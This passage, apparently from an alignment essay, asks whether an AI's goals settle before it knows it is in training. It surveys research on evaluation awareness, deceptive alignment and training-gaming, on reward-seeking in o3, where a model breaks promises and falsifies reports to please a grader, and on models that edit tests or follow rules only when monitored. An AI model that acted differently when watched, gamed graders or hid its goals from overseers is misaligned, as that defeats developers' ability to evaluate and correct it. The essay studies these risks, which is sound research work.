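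These reports come from engineers building products, so they lack the controls of the probe experiments. But they show the model's behaviour changing with its own estimate of its position, which a successful probe can't show. The estimate was wrong often enough that the true position alone can't explain the behaviour. The behaviour was gone by Opus 4.5, so it was probably a quirk of a particular model and not something that always comes with awareness of the window.

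### Telling a test from real use

Researchers know more about whether models recognize what *kind* of situation they are in, especially whether someone is testing them. This ability, *evaluation awareness*, is a part of situational awareness. It is useful for the question of timing because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, published copies of the model from successive stages of training:

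1. *Pretraining* on a large body of text, which produces the base model.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example replies.
3. *Direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of better and worse replies to the same prompt.
4. *Reinforcement learning* on tasks whose answers software can check, which produces the "Think" version.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that separates tests from real use. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair matched in content and style, but one indicated a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They computed the direction as the average difference between the models' internal states on the two versions. They then tested whether it could sort other prompts, half of them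 real conversations with users and half from a benchmark that tests honesty.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real conversation gets a higher "real use" score than a randomly chosen test prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In all six models, including two sizes of Olmo 3, the best layer scored above 0.7. But results varied a lot between layers, and at several layers of the Olmo models the direction did worse than guessing.

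The base versions of Olmo 3 could already partly separate the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation, and the later stages changed it little. Heidari and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between any two later stages was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. Between the base model and the later stages, it was 0.72 for the smaller Olmo and 0.83 for the larger, or about 44 and 34 degrees.

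Whatever this direction represents, a rough version of it existed before developers had rewarded the model for anything. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it substantially, and later training stages barely changed it. That might be partly because the later stages changed the weights less. The study has only one checkpoint of each model from before fine-tuning, so it can't show when during pretraining the direction appeared.

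The direction was a poor guide to what the models wrote. Another language model judged their replies to 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark, looking for signs that they suspected a test. These are the percentages of replies with any such sign, however weak:

| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
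| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention tests, and for most models a random direction predicted this about as well. But pushing the internal state towards the "test" side made the models mention tests more often, even in the base versions. This effect grew with each training stage in the smaller Olmo model, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base version.

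Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) also studied pretraining in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. They gave 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, to five checkpoints of the base model saved between the start of pretraining and step 656,000. At the last checkpoint, only about 1.2% of the written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. The results for the earlier checkpoints are hard to interpret because those models could barely produce the written reasoning in which they might have mentioned a test. The share of replies that contained properly separated reasoning rose from none to 68% over the same period.

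After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate sharply, preference optimization lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average across five benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues' figures for the larger Olmo don't show the drop after preference optimization, perhaps because they used a different kind of prompt.

Bharadwaj and Kirk traced the first rise to the training data. Olmo learned to imitate replies from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of those replies to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned the possibility of a test. In the data for preference optimization, only 8% of the preferred replies and 1.6% of the rejected ones did. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that this lower rate explains the fall. One reader of their post objected that preference optimization depends on the difference between preferred and rejected replies, so it should have pushed the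 rate up. That seems right, and it leaves the fall unexplained. The developers haven't released the replies from reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check whether the second rise has a similar source.

Less information is available about the large commercial models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests more often as its training went on. By the end, it mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, although Anthropic had trained the two models differently. Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that the awareness isn't an accident of one badly designed training environment.

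Models also seem to act on their suspicion that they are being tested. Bharadwaj and Kirk describe earlier work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in replies that mentioned a test than in other replies. Part of that gap could arise because the most alarming requests prompt both suspicion and refusal. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared replies to the same question, the gap varied a lot during training, though reinforcement learning seemed to widen it. OpenAI also reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has affected the results of alignment tests.

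### Bigger models and better clues

Larger models generally seem better at this. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. They report a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies its score by a fixed factor.

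The law may not be as general as the title suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, and their appendix shows that evaluation awareness in those models didn't rise with size. Their score measures how far a probe's AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that sorts prompts backwards counts as evidence of awareness. When they gave one model the same prompts in three different chat formats, its score was substantially higher with the developer's own format than with the other two.

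That last result raises the possibility that models recognize the layout of a test and not its purpose, since a multiple-choice question looks like an exam question regardless of who asks it. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Devbunova, which warns that probes may be detecting the format of the prompts.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. Over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion weights concerned formatting or artificial-looking details, such as an invented website. For models with around 12 billion weights, that share was about 60%, and roughly another 35% of the reasons involved recognizing a known benchmark or reasoning about why someone would ask such a thing.

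A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the influence, compared with about 45% in the larger. They then had another model rewrite prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, removing the wording that suggested a test but keeping the meaning. This changed the classification in 48% of cases on average. For models of this size, much of what looks like awareness of being tested depends on how the prompt is worded.

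### Signs of training

For the objection about episodes, whether a model knows it is in training matters more than whether it knows it is being tested. Some developers train networks with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network's activity so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They turn dropout off when the model goes into use. A model that could notice dropout would therefore have evidence outside the text that it was in training.

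Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise (small random changes) applied to their activations. Heidari and colleagues class the paper as research on "training awareness". The practical importance of this cue is doubtful, because developers train many large language models without dropout. But the result shows that the evidence available to a model isn't limited to what it reads.

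### The kind of episode and the particular episode

If the coin collector had a perfect detector for training, the detector would indicate training in both episode 4,017 and episode 4,018. The collector would know what kind of episode it was in, but it couldn't use the detector to tell this episode from the next, or even to learn that there was a next one. A goal of "coins while in training" would cover every training episode, so a collector with that goal would dig the mine in episode 4,017 to have more coins in episode 4,018.

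A detector for tests has the same limitation, and it might not concern the model's own situation at all. Heidari and colleagues cite 2025 work by Needham and colleagues showing that leading models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. A model can do that without representing its own situation. The direction in Olmo's base model could reflect this ability, because its pretraining text must have included many documents that looked like tests and many that looked like conversations, and distinguishing them helps to predict what comes next.

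Researchers could separate the two possibilities by putting test material into an ordinary conversation. For example, a teacher might paste in a problem from a mathematics benchmark and ask the model to make the wording friendlier. If the internal state still moves to the "test" side, the direction probably tracks the appearance of the text. If the state doesn't move, the direction more likely tracks what is happening to the model.

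Detecting self-location among episodes would be harder for a probe. Suppose a model plays several rounds of the coin game and keeps notes between rounds, so that it can think about coins in any of them. The probe would need to pick out the model's representation of the *current* round, using the same coefficients in round 3 as in round 30. Such a representation would be the internal counterpart of an indexical. Neither study of the Olmo checkpoints tested for one. Both looked for signs that a model recognizes a test, and those signs could go from absent to very strong without the model ever representing an episode as one among others.

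The research on replies and context windows is closer to what an episode-bounded goal requires, because it concerns how much of the reply or window is left. But a model, like an agent that learns to use a clock, can have that information without having any about other episodes.

### Reading about training before receiving rewards

All the probe studies above used language models, which are first trained on text, so they are a poor match for the coin collector in the objection, which comes to want coins before it has any concept of an episode.

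That story fits an agent that starts with random weights and learns only by playing. Coins influence its training from the first update. It may learn to track time, as the small agents in the timing experiments did, but if everything resets between rounds, it could be no closer to the idea of a round after a million rounds than after a thousand.

Suppose developers reward a pretrained language model for playing the same game. Its pretraining text covered video games, exams, chess matches and probably reinforcement learning, including the word "episode". The prompt may also state that the round lasts ten minutes and that a new one will follow. On its first rewarded attempt, the model can already use this information to distinguish the current round from the next, without having to learn from the coins that rounds exist.

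Text collected before a training run can describe how such runs usually work and what earlier models were like, but not what happens in that run. In Carlsmith's terms, pretraining supplies much general information but little self-locating information. The model has to get the rest from its circumstances, such as a statement in the prompt, a token count, the format of a question or perhaps noise in its own activity. Some of these cues are available only once the later stages of training have begun.

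The results for Olmo 3 are consistent with this order. The base model roughly distinguishes tests from real use, which it could have learned to do from its training text. The distinction becomes sharper during supervised fine-tuning, when the model starts to converse as an assistant. But the same stage trained it to imitate thousands of passages by DeepSeek-R1 about whether it was being tested. Olmo may have learned to write such remarks as part of the assistant's style before they expressed any knowledge of its own situation, and counting them can't determine when they began to express it.

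A language model can therefore have the concept of an episode from pretraining, before it is first rewarded for collecting coins, which weakens one step of the objection. The model may still learn a goal that doesn't involve the concept, because training on isolated rounds rewards a bounded goal and an unbounded one equally.

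## When do goals form, relative to that knowledge?

The objection's third premise is that a model's goals settle before it has situational awareness. Goals settle in two steps, which can be far apart. A goal *forms* when the model's behaviour starts to steer towards some outcome. It *crystallizes* when further training still improves the model's abilities but no longer changes what it aims at.

Suppose the coin collector starts heading for anything gold after 5% of its training, when the only gold things are coins. Halfway through, its developers add gold cupcakes, which earn nothing, and the collector learns to ignore them. After that it pursues only coins, and further training just makes it faster. Its goal formed at 5% and crystallized some time after 50%. If it learned about episodes at 30%, its goal had already formed, but training could still change it. The third premise therefore requires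 goals to crystallize early, and evidence that they form early isn't enough to support it.

Crystallization is also harder to observe. Researchers can look for a goal in a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training), but they have to compare several to see whether the goal has stopped changing. Even across several checkpoints, the collector's goal would have looked settled at 45%, because its training had not yet distinguished coins from other gold things.

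### Why a goal might stop changing

Carlsmith describes the *crystallization hypothesis*, an idea from research on models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. It holds that once a model deliberately aims at reward in the episode, or at exactly what its developers specified, training improves the model's knowledge and skills but doesn't change its goal. Such a goal already makes the best use of the model's abilities for earning reward, so changing it would only reduce the reward.

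This usually implies the opposite order from the objection. A model can't aim at reward until it knows something about its training, so its goal would crystallize after situational awareness. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes the same order in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* In his scenario, a model learns how its training works, its goals become long-term, and it then does what training rewards in order to protect them. Hubinger says the goals have by then "essentially crystallized". A model whose goal is stamps does what training rewards just as well as one whose goal is paperclips, so training doesn't push the model from one goal to the other.

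For the third premise to be true, a goal would have to earn maximal reward before the model knows about training. This can happen when episodes are isolated, because "coins over all time" then earns as much as any goal could. No update pushes against that goal, but nothing keeps it from changing either. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a similar worry about the crystallization hypothesis: if many goals earn the same reward, a model's goal might "float around" among them. In the collector's case, a weak pressure such as a preference for smaller weights might turn the unlimited goal into a bounded one, or the reverse.

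Carlsmith has further reasons not to assume that goals crystallize. The hypothesis makes most sense if a model has a separate slot for its goal, which training can leave alone while improving everything else. He imagines a trillionaire who offers an altruist billions to give away if the altruist first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. The altruist, who has no interest in bricks, accepts and is attached to a machine that adjusts every neuron to make good stacking more likely. If the hypothesis held for people, the altruist could keep the same values just by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would more likely come to love well-stacked bricks and be revolted by badly stacked ones. The habits and tastes that make people good at a task are partly what they care about, so improving the skill without affecting the values would be hard.

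Training also has what Carlsmith calls slack, meaning that it may not remove a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward. A model could then keep such a goal long after it understood its situation, and the goal could continue to change. In his example, a scientist AI comes to understand the training process but doesn't yet act on this. Its goals continue to develop, and it later starts wanting to understand as much of the universe as it can. This order is the reverse of the one in the objection, and Carlsmith treats both as real possibilities.

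### Goals that come from reflection

A model may have no definite goal for much of its training. Carlsmith suggests that training a model to collect coins might at first produce only a mix of habits, impulses and vague attractions that favour picking up coins, which could be enough to do well. The model might later reflect on these tendencies, try to put them in order, and conclude that what it "really wants" is as many coins as possible over all time.

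He compares this with people who reflected on the mix of desires evolution gave them and decided, through moral philosophy, that these desires committed them to caring about the distant future.

On this account, the third premise places goal formation too early. Before the model reflects on its motives, there may be no fact about whether it wants coins in this episode or coins forever, because habits that work within ten minutes fit either goal. A model that can examine its own motives probably already knows a fair amount about what it is, so situational awareness would be present when the goal takes its final form and could influence it.

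Carlsmith is sceptical about how much to expect from reflection, though. Plenty of people never systematize their values and can still do demanding intellectual work. People who do reflect often still choose short-term goals. He worries that AI safety researchers, many of whom care a great deal about the far future, too readily assume that any rational mind would come to care about it too.

### Wheaton's argument about order

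The order of events is central to Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. *Deceptive alignment* is the situation in Hubinger's scenario, in which a model with the wrong goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Wheaton identifies four properties that a model needs for this:

1. *Goal-directedness*: it pursues some goal in the outside world.
2. *Long horizons*: it will give up some of what it wants now to get more later, including in other episodes.
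3. *Understanding of the training goal*: it has a concept of what its developers are training it to do.
4. *Situational awareness*: it knows that it is a model in training and that its actions affect how training will change it.

The timing of the third property matters most. Wheaton thinks the dangerous case is when a model becomes goal-directed before it understands the training goal, and develops long horizons and situational awareness before it gains that understanding or at about the same time.

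He reasons from what is easiest for gradient descent. Suppose developers want a model to follow instructions within ethical limits, and the model already has a concept of this when it starts to pursue goals. Training can then attach the model's motivation to that concept, without needing to build and maintain a separate goal. The concept may be inaccurate, but a model that pursues its best idea of what the developers want isn't deceiving anyone. When that idea is wrong, the model loses reward, which pushes the idea closer to the truth.

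If the model instead pursues a goal such as making paperclips before it understands the training goal, it will later have two separate concepts, one for what it wants and one for what training rewards. This doesn't matter much if its horizon is still short. Wheaton expects developers to include situations where the two lead to different behaviour, so training has time to correct the goal before the model has any motive to hide it. But if the model already has a long horizon and knows that it is in training, it can start pretending to share its developers' goal as soon as it works out what that goal is.

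Wheaton argues that language models are unlikely to get long horizons or situational awareness from pretraining. Pretraining scores each predicted token separately, so a model gains nothing by predicting one token badly to improve a later one. He also thinks that most internet text isn't about the model's own situation, and that knowing it is in training wouldn't help the model predict that text. Finally, he argues that gradient descent makes tiny changes to the weights, and a small increase in either property is useful for deception only if the model already has the other.

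This last step shows only that the benefits of deception wouldn't produce situational awareness. A model could acquire it for other reasons. Hubinger notes that a language model has to learn a lot about machine learning to predict research papers, and that knowing its own circumstances would help it act in the world or answer questions about itself. He said in 2022 that language models at the time had knowledge of machine learning but not of their own circumstances. The base versions of Olmo 3 could already roughly separate tests from real use, which suggests that pretraining now supplies at least some relevant information.

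Wheaton's view only partly supports the objection. If he is right, situational awareness develops late, but so do long-term goals, and both have to come from later training. Pretraining would leave a model with a good deal of general knowledge but no settled aims.

Wheaton's argument about existing concepts also seems to suggest a hopeful reply. If a model already has the concept of an episode when its goals form, training could limit its goal to the episode as easily as it ties the goal to instructions. But Wheaton relies on situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and in isolated episodes a goal leads to the same behaviour with or without the time limit.

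### Does the order matter?

Hubinger replied to Wheaton that the order is likely to be very important, at least if training is *path-dependent*. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hubinger and Hebbar, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, the mechanisms that a network learns early tend to survive and determine what it can easily learn next, so researchers could examine a half-trained model and predict much about the finished one. When it is low, different runs converge on nearly the same solution, and the order in which the network learned things hardly affects the result.

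Hubinger and Hebbar illustrate how early signs can mislead in the second case. A network may learn one of two competing mechanisms, and whichever it learns looks stable for most of training, until a third mechanism appears and destroys both. If that third mechanism were a general ability to plan, for example, it might replace an early goal that had seemed fixed.

The third premise therefore assumes a good deal of path dependence. An early goal has to survive everything the network learns afterwards, including the knowledge that makes up situational awareness.

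Evidence is mixed on whether the path a model takes through training affects what it ends up learning. Hubinger cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalized in the same way to new tasks, and others very differently. In reinforcement learning, too, the same setup may succeed in one run and fail in another. Other evidence suggests that the path matters less. Networks that learn arithmetic can spend a long time on poor solutions and then arrive at the exact algorithm, a phenomenon called grokking. Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until some happen to perform well. The two methods have fairly similar chances of ending up with any particular solution, as if the intermediate steps of gradient descent made little difference.

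In his talk, Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter, but he points out that the BERT results are weaker evidence than they look. Those results show that random differences between runs can affect the outcome, whereas the question about goals is whether a network has to build its properties in a certain order. A process could depend heavily on its random starting point and very little on order. Carlsmith considers it more relevant that developers train models in stages, since the sequence of tasks seems to affect the final model.

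There may also be no single answer for all of machine learning, as one reader of Hubinger and Hebbar's essay argued. The stages of a language model's training differ a lot, and the transition from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a likely place for path dependence. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the alignment research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in which reinforcement learning strengthens strategies the model already tries. Which strategy comes to dominate can therefore depend on the model's earlier inclinations.

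### A model of when reward-seeking emerges

*Reward-seeking* means thinking about what a grader rewards and acting on it. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training should produce it. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let *p* be the share of attempts that do, *S* their average reward, and *L* the average reward of the others. The overall average is then

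*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose that reasoning about reward helps at first, with *S* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.3, but the model does it in only 1% of its attempts. The average is 0.303. Increasing *p* would raise it, so training favours reward-seeking, but progress is slow because only one attempt in a hundred gives the algorithm anything to reinforce. The other 99 give the model practice at the task itself. If that practice brings *L* up to the level of *S* before reward-seeking has spread, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stays rare. (*S* can rise too, though the model gets much less practice at it.)

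Training on many kinds of task can let reward-seeking overtake task-specific tricks. A trick that works in one game is often useless in another, but asking what the grader wants may help in all of them, so each task strengthens that habit for the others. In the essay's calculations, reward-seeking became dominant once the number of tasks passed a threshold. The rarer the habit was at the start, the higher the threshold, and each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplied the threshold by roughly the same factor.

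The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the one that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help on attempts that involve reasoning about reward. Its model has not yet been compared with real training runs, and the essay proposes small experiments with language models to do this. Still, whatever the exact numbers in the model, training can reinforce thoughts about a grader only if the AI being trained sometimes has them, so this particular aim can't form before the AI knows something about grading.

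### Reward-seeking during a real training run

Measurements from OpenAI's o3 model show one aim changing over a production training run. The coding-style experiments described earlier come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The invented documents covered four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) and three points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, two for each combination of a pair of authorities and a point of style, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

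Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's influence on style grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed it. The effect changed comparatively little for pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users against leadership. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing or recalling the invented documents, the effect should have grown for every pair.

The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the effect may have shrunk slightly for some pairs. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results varied.

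They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
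| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

In other tests, which the researchers designed to bring out reward-seeking, both checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. This suggests that the early checkpoint already had the relevant knowledge and that the model's response to it changed later, which is the opposite of what the third premise predicts. This evidence calls for caution, however, because both checkpoints also acted to please the grader at similar rates in these tests, in 39% to 42% of transcripts, so the tests alone would have shown little change.

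The method has some support from models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this version had learned its aim less firmly than the others.

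Another experiment bears on crystallization. Redwood Research had given two released models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, more reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this extra training raised the grader's average influence on one point of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Further training could therefore still change how much these models deferred to a grader, whatever aims they had at release.

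Reports on Anthropic's models are consistent with this pattern, though the evidence is less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training already speculated about what a grader might check. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Højmark and colleagues note that these findings concern awareness of graders and don't measure reward-seeking itself. The findings do suggest that knowledge of grading can appear early and that a model can make more use of it as training continues.

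### Agents trained from nothing and language models

Half of the third premise is easy to accept for an agent that starts with random weights. Hubinger describes an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. It had no text to read and no concept of training, so its aim formed before situational awareness.

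The goal may not have crystallized by then, because if developers move the coin, the agent loses reward until it learns to look for it. An early goal is safe from correction only if nothing later in training distinguishes it from a better one. The time limit on a coin collector's goal meets this condition when episodes are isolated, so the premise that goals form before situational awareness may be true here, or at least nothing would force the goal to change. But an agent like this may never gain situational awareness, and the premise would then be true only for that reason.

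Language models fit the premise badly. They have the concept of an episode before developers reward them for anything, and they learn more about their own situation during the same stages of training that shape their aims. o3's sensitivity to the grader was still growing late in reinforcement learning, well after the model could reason about graders. A defender of the premise could say that a deeper goal had settled earlier and only the means of pursuing it changed, since a model might please graders for the sake of something else. The measurements can't rule this out, but they don't support it either.

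The o3 results come from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, so they can't show when reward-seeking first appeared. They also concern whose approval the model seeks, not over what period it wants that approval. A model that breaks a promise to please the grader might want reward only in the current episode or in every later episode too, and it would behave the same way in these tests either way. To find out when a time limit on the goal forms, researchers would have to offer each checkpoint a choice like the coin collector's mine, then keep training to see whether its answer changes.

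## What follows if goals form first, and what if knowledge comes first?

According to the objection, the coin collector's goal won't be episode-bounded because the collector learns to want coins before it knows that other episodes exist. But when the goal forms, the collector knows about only ten minutes, so the goal doesn't yet rank anything that happens after them. Whether the goal is episode-bounded depends on what happens when the collector learns about the other episodes.

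### How "get coins" extends to new episodes

Suppose the collector learns, perhaps from a line in its instructions, that this round is one of thousands and that there are coins in the others too. It can now consider digging the mine, which would bring 5 coins in this round and 9 in the next, instead of 8 and 2. Its old preferences never compared outcomes like these, and at least three goals fit all of those preferences:

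- *Coins in this episode.* The collector picks up coins, because 8 is more than 5.
- *Coins over all time.* It digs, because 14 is more than 10.
- *Coins collected by me.* Its choice depends on whether it counts the collector in the next round as itself.

Developers often copy a model and run it on different computers, sometimes within a single episode. Carlsmith thinks this is relevant to what a model will count as itself, though he has no strong view on whether models will develop goals that depend on the answer. The weights also change between episodes, so the collector would have to decide whether an updated network is the same collector.

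This is a small case of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces that model, a goal defined in the old one may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature in terms of moving atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states the agent should prefer.

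De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching each state in the new model to the old state, or mixture of old states, that it most resembles. He tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. A program searches for the matching that lets each model best predict the other's predictions, such as where a step to the left leads and what the agent will see there. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the middle cell about equally between the old corridor's two middle cells. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which seems right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

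The same method would carry over part of the collector's goal. Minute 3 of the next episode looks and behaves like minute 3 of this one, so both would match minute 3 in the old model, and having eight coins would be equally good in either. But the matching only assigns values to individual states. It doesn't determine whether the collector should add up the values from different episodes or count only one episode's, because the old model had only one episode. The corridor agent doesn't have this problem because its new corridor still has just one right-hand end. The matching also depends on how states behave, not on their labels, so it doesn't single out the current episode from others that behave the same way.

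Later work has looked for conditions under which concepts are sure to survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables, and identify conditions that guarantee a translation from one set of variables to the other. A result like this might explain why the concept of a coin survives the discovery of new episodes. But translation can't add a time limit to the collector's goal, because the collector's old model had no variable for one.

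Developers could instead define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its possible inputs stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc mentions AIXI, a theoretical agent that always maximizes the values in its reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what an agent does to the world, and an agent may manipulate a reward signal. It also wouldn't settle the collector's question, because rewards from later episodes arrive through the same channel and the goal would still need a rule about when to stop counting.

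How a real network would extend its goal is an empirical question. Carlsmith offers one reason to expect the unlimited version: goals may not come with time limits by default. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment takes extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. He compares this with people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their control, not because it matters less to them. This makes the objection's conclusion plausible for some agents, but far from inevitable.

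### Three routes to a goal beyond the episode

If the collector does come to want coins over all time, its next move depends on what it knows about training. *Training-gaming* means performing well in training because one understands the training process and aims at reward. Carlsmith describes three routes to a beyond-episode goal that motivates it:

1. **An early goal.** The model wants coins over all time before it has situational awareness. Later it learns that it is in training and starts training-gaming to protect the goal.
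2. **A late goal.** The model already has situational awareness when it acquires the goal, but for reasons unrelated to training-gaming. The scientist AI that came to want to understand the universe is an example.
3. **A goal that training lengthens.** The model has situational awareness and a short-term goal. Gradient descent extends the goal because a model with a long-term goal would engage in training-gaming and so earn more reward.

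In the objection, the collector behaves well until training ends so that it can keep its early goal. Carlsmith isn't sure that this strategy is as obvious as people often assume. It works only if training-gaming protects the goal, and his example of the brick-stacking altruist suggests that it may not. The later benefit also has to be likely and large enough to justify what the model gives up. A model that can solve its mathematics problem well enough within the episode has little reason to seek power so that it can keep rechecking the answer. As a partial comparison, many people have long-term goals and understand natural selection, but they don't usually try to spread their genes as widely as possible as a means to those goals.

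On the other hand, the collector wouldn't need to know much about itself. Carlsmith notes that a model could decide it will do better to score well now and learn more later, "whoever it is" and whatever the date. So training-gaming may require less self-location than a goal about "this episode", if that goal requires the model to pick out its own episode among many.

### The period in which training can correct the goal

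Carlsmith suggests offering early on trades like the mine, which relies on a period when the collector knows about later episodes but not about training. During that period, a collector that wants coins over all time digs and loses 3 coins' worth of reward, and the training update pushes against whatever led it to dig.

Once the collector declines the mine to protect its goal, it earns full reward. The update therefore no longer pushes against the goal, and may strengthen the reasoning that led the collector to decline.

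Developers could easily miss the opportunity. They may not know when situational awareness arrives, and they may be unable to delay it. A capable language model learns so much in pretraining that it may soon work out its own situation. Carlsmith thinks the most important obstacle is that training may not cover enough cases. Mines expose a desire for later coins, but a model might want to satisfy its curiosity or gain power instead, and developers would have to think of a different temptation for each.

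Even if training includes the right temptation, it may occur too rarely to change the goal. Suppose a fraction *α* of training episodes contain a mine. A collector that always digs loses 3 of its 8 coins in those episodes and nothing in the rest, so it loses an average of 3*α* coins per episode. With one mine per thousand episodes, that is 0.003 coins, or less than 0.04% of its reward. A training run that gets within 1% of the best possible score could therefore leave the goal unchanged.

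Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They scale rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds some policy whose average score is within *ε* of the best. Let *α* be the fraction of training situations in which pursuing a substitute goal can reduce the reward. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training might find a policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly. That policy loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most *α*. The theorem shows only that training could find this policy, because it doesn't model which of the acceptable policies a network tends to learn.

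Their remedy is to choose the training situations adversarially. An agent's *regret* in a situation is the best possible score minus the agent's score. A second program searches for situations where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those. For the digging collector, regret is 3 in episodes with a mine and 0 in the others, so the program would keep choosing episodes with a mine until the collector stopped digging. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within *ε* of the minimum, it scores within *ε* of the best on any mixture of the situations that the program can choose from.

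They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in one corner, so a mouse that always went there did well most of the time. Standard training sometimes produced a mouse that went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The regret-based methods did so less often, but they didn't eliminate the problem.

The guarantee covers only situations that the program can construct. A collector that recognizes training can decline every mine it meets there and have zero regret, while a real opportunity after training may fall outside those situations. Adversarial selection therefore makes good use of the period for correction, but it can't restore that period once it has ended.

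Reward can make the problem worse at that point. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model the goal of helping as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works. They found that further reinforcement learning strengthened its tendency to follow company rules only when monitored. Every rewarded episode was monitored, so the model earned the same reward whether it always followed the rules or followed them only when observed.

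### When the model already knows about reward

Now suppose the collector is a language model that understands training before its goals are settled. It can then aim for high reward in the current episode, so it is more likely to become a reward-on-the-episode seeker.

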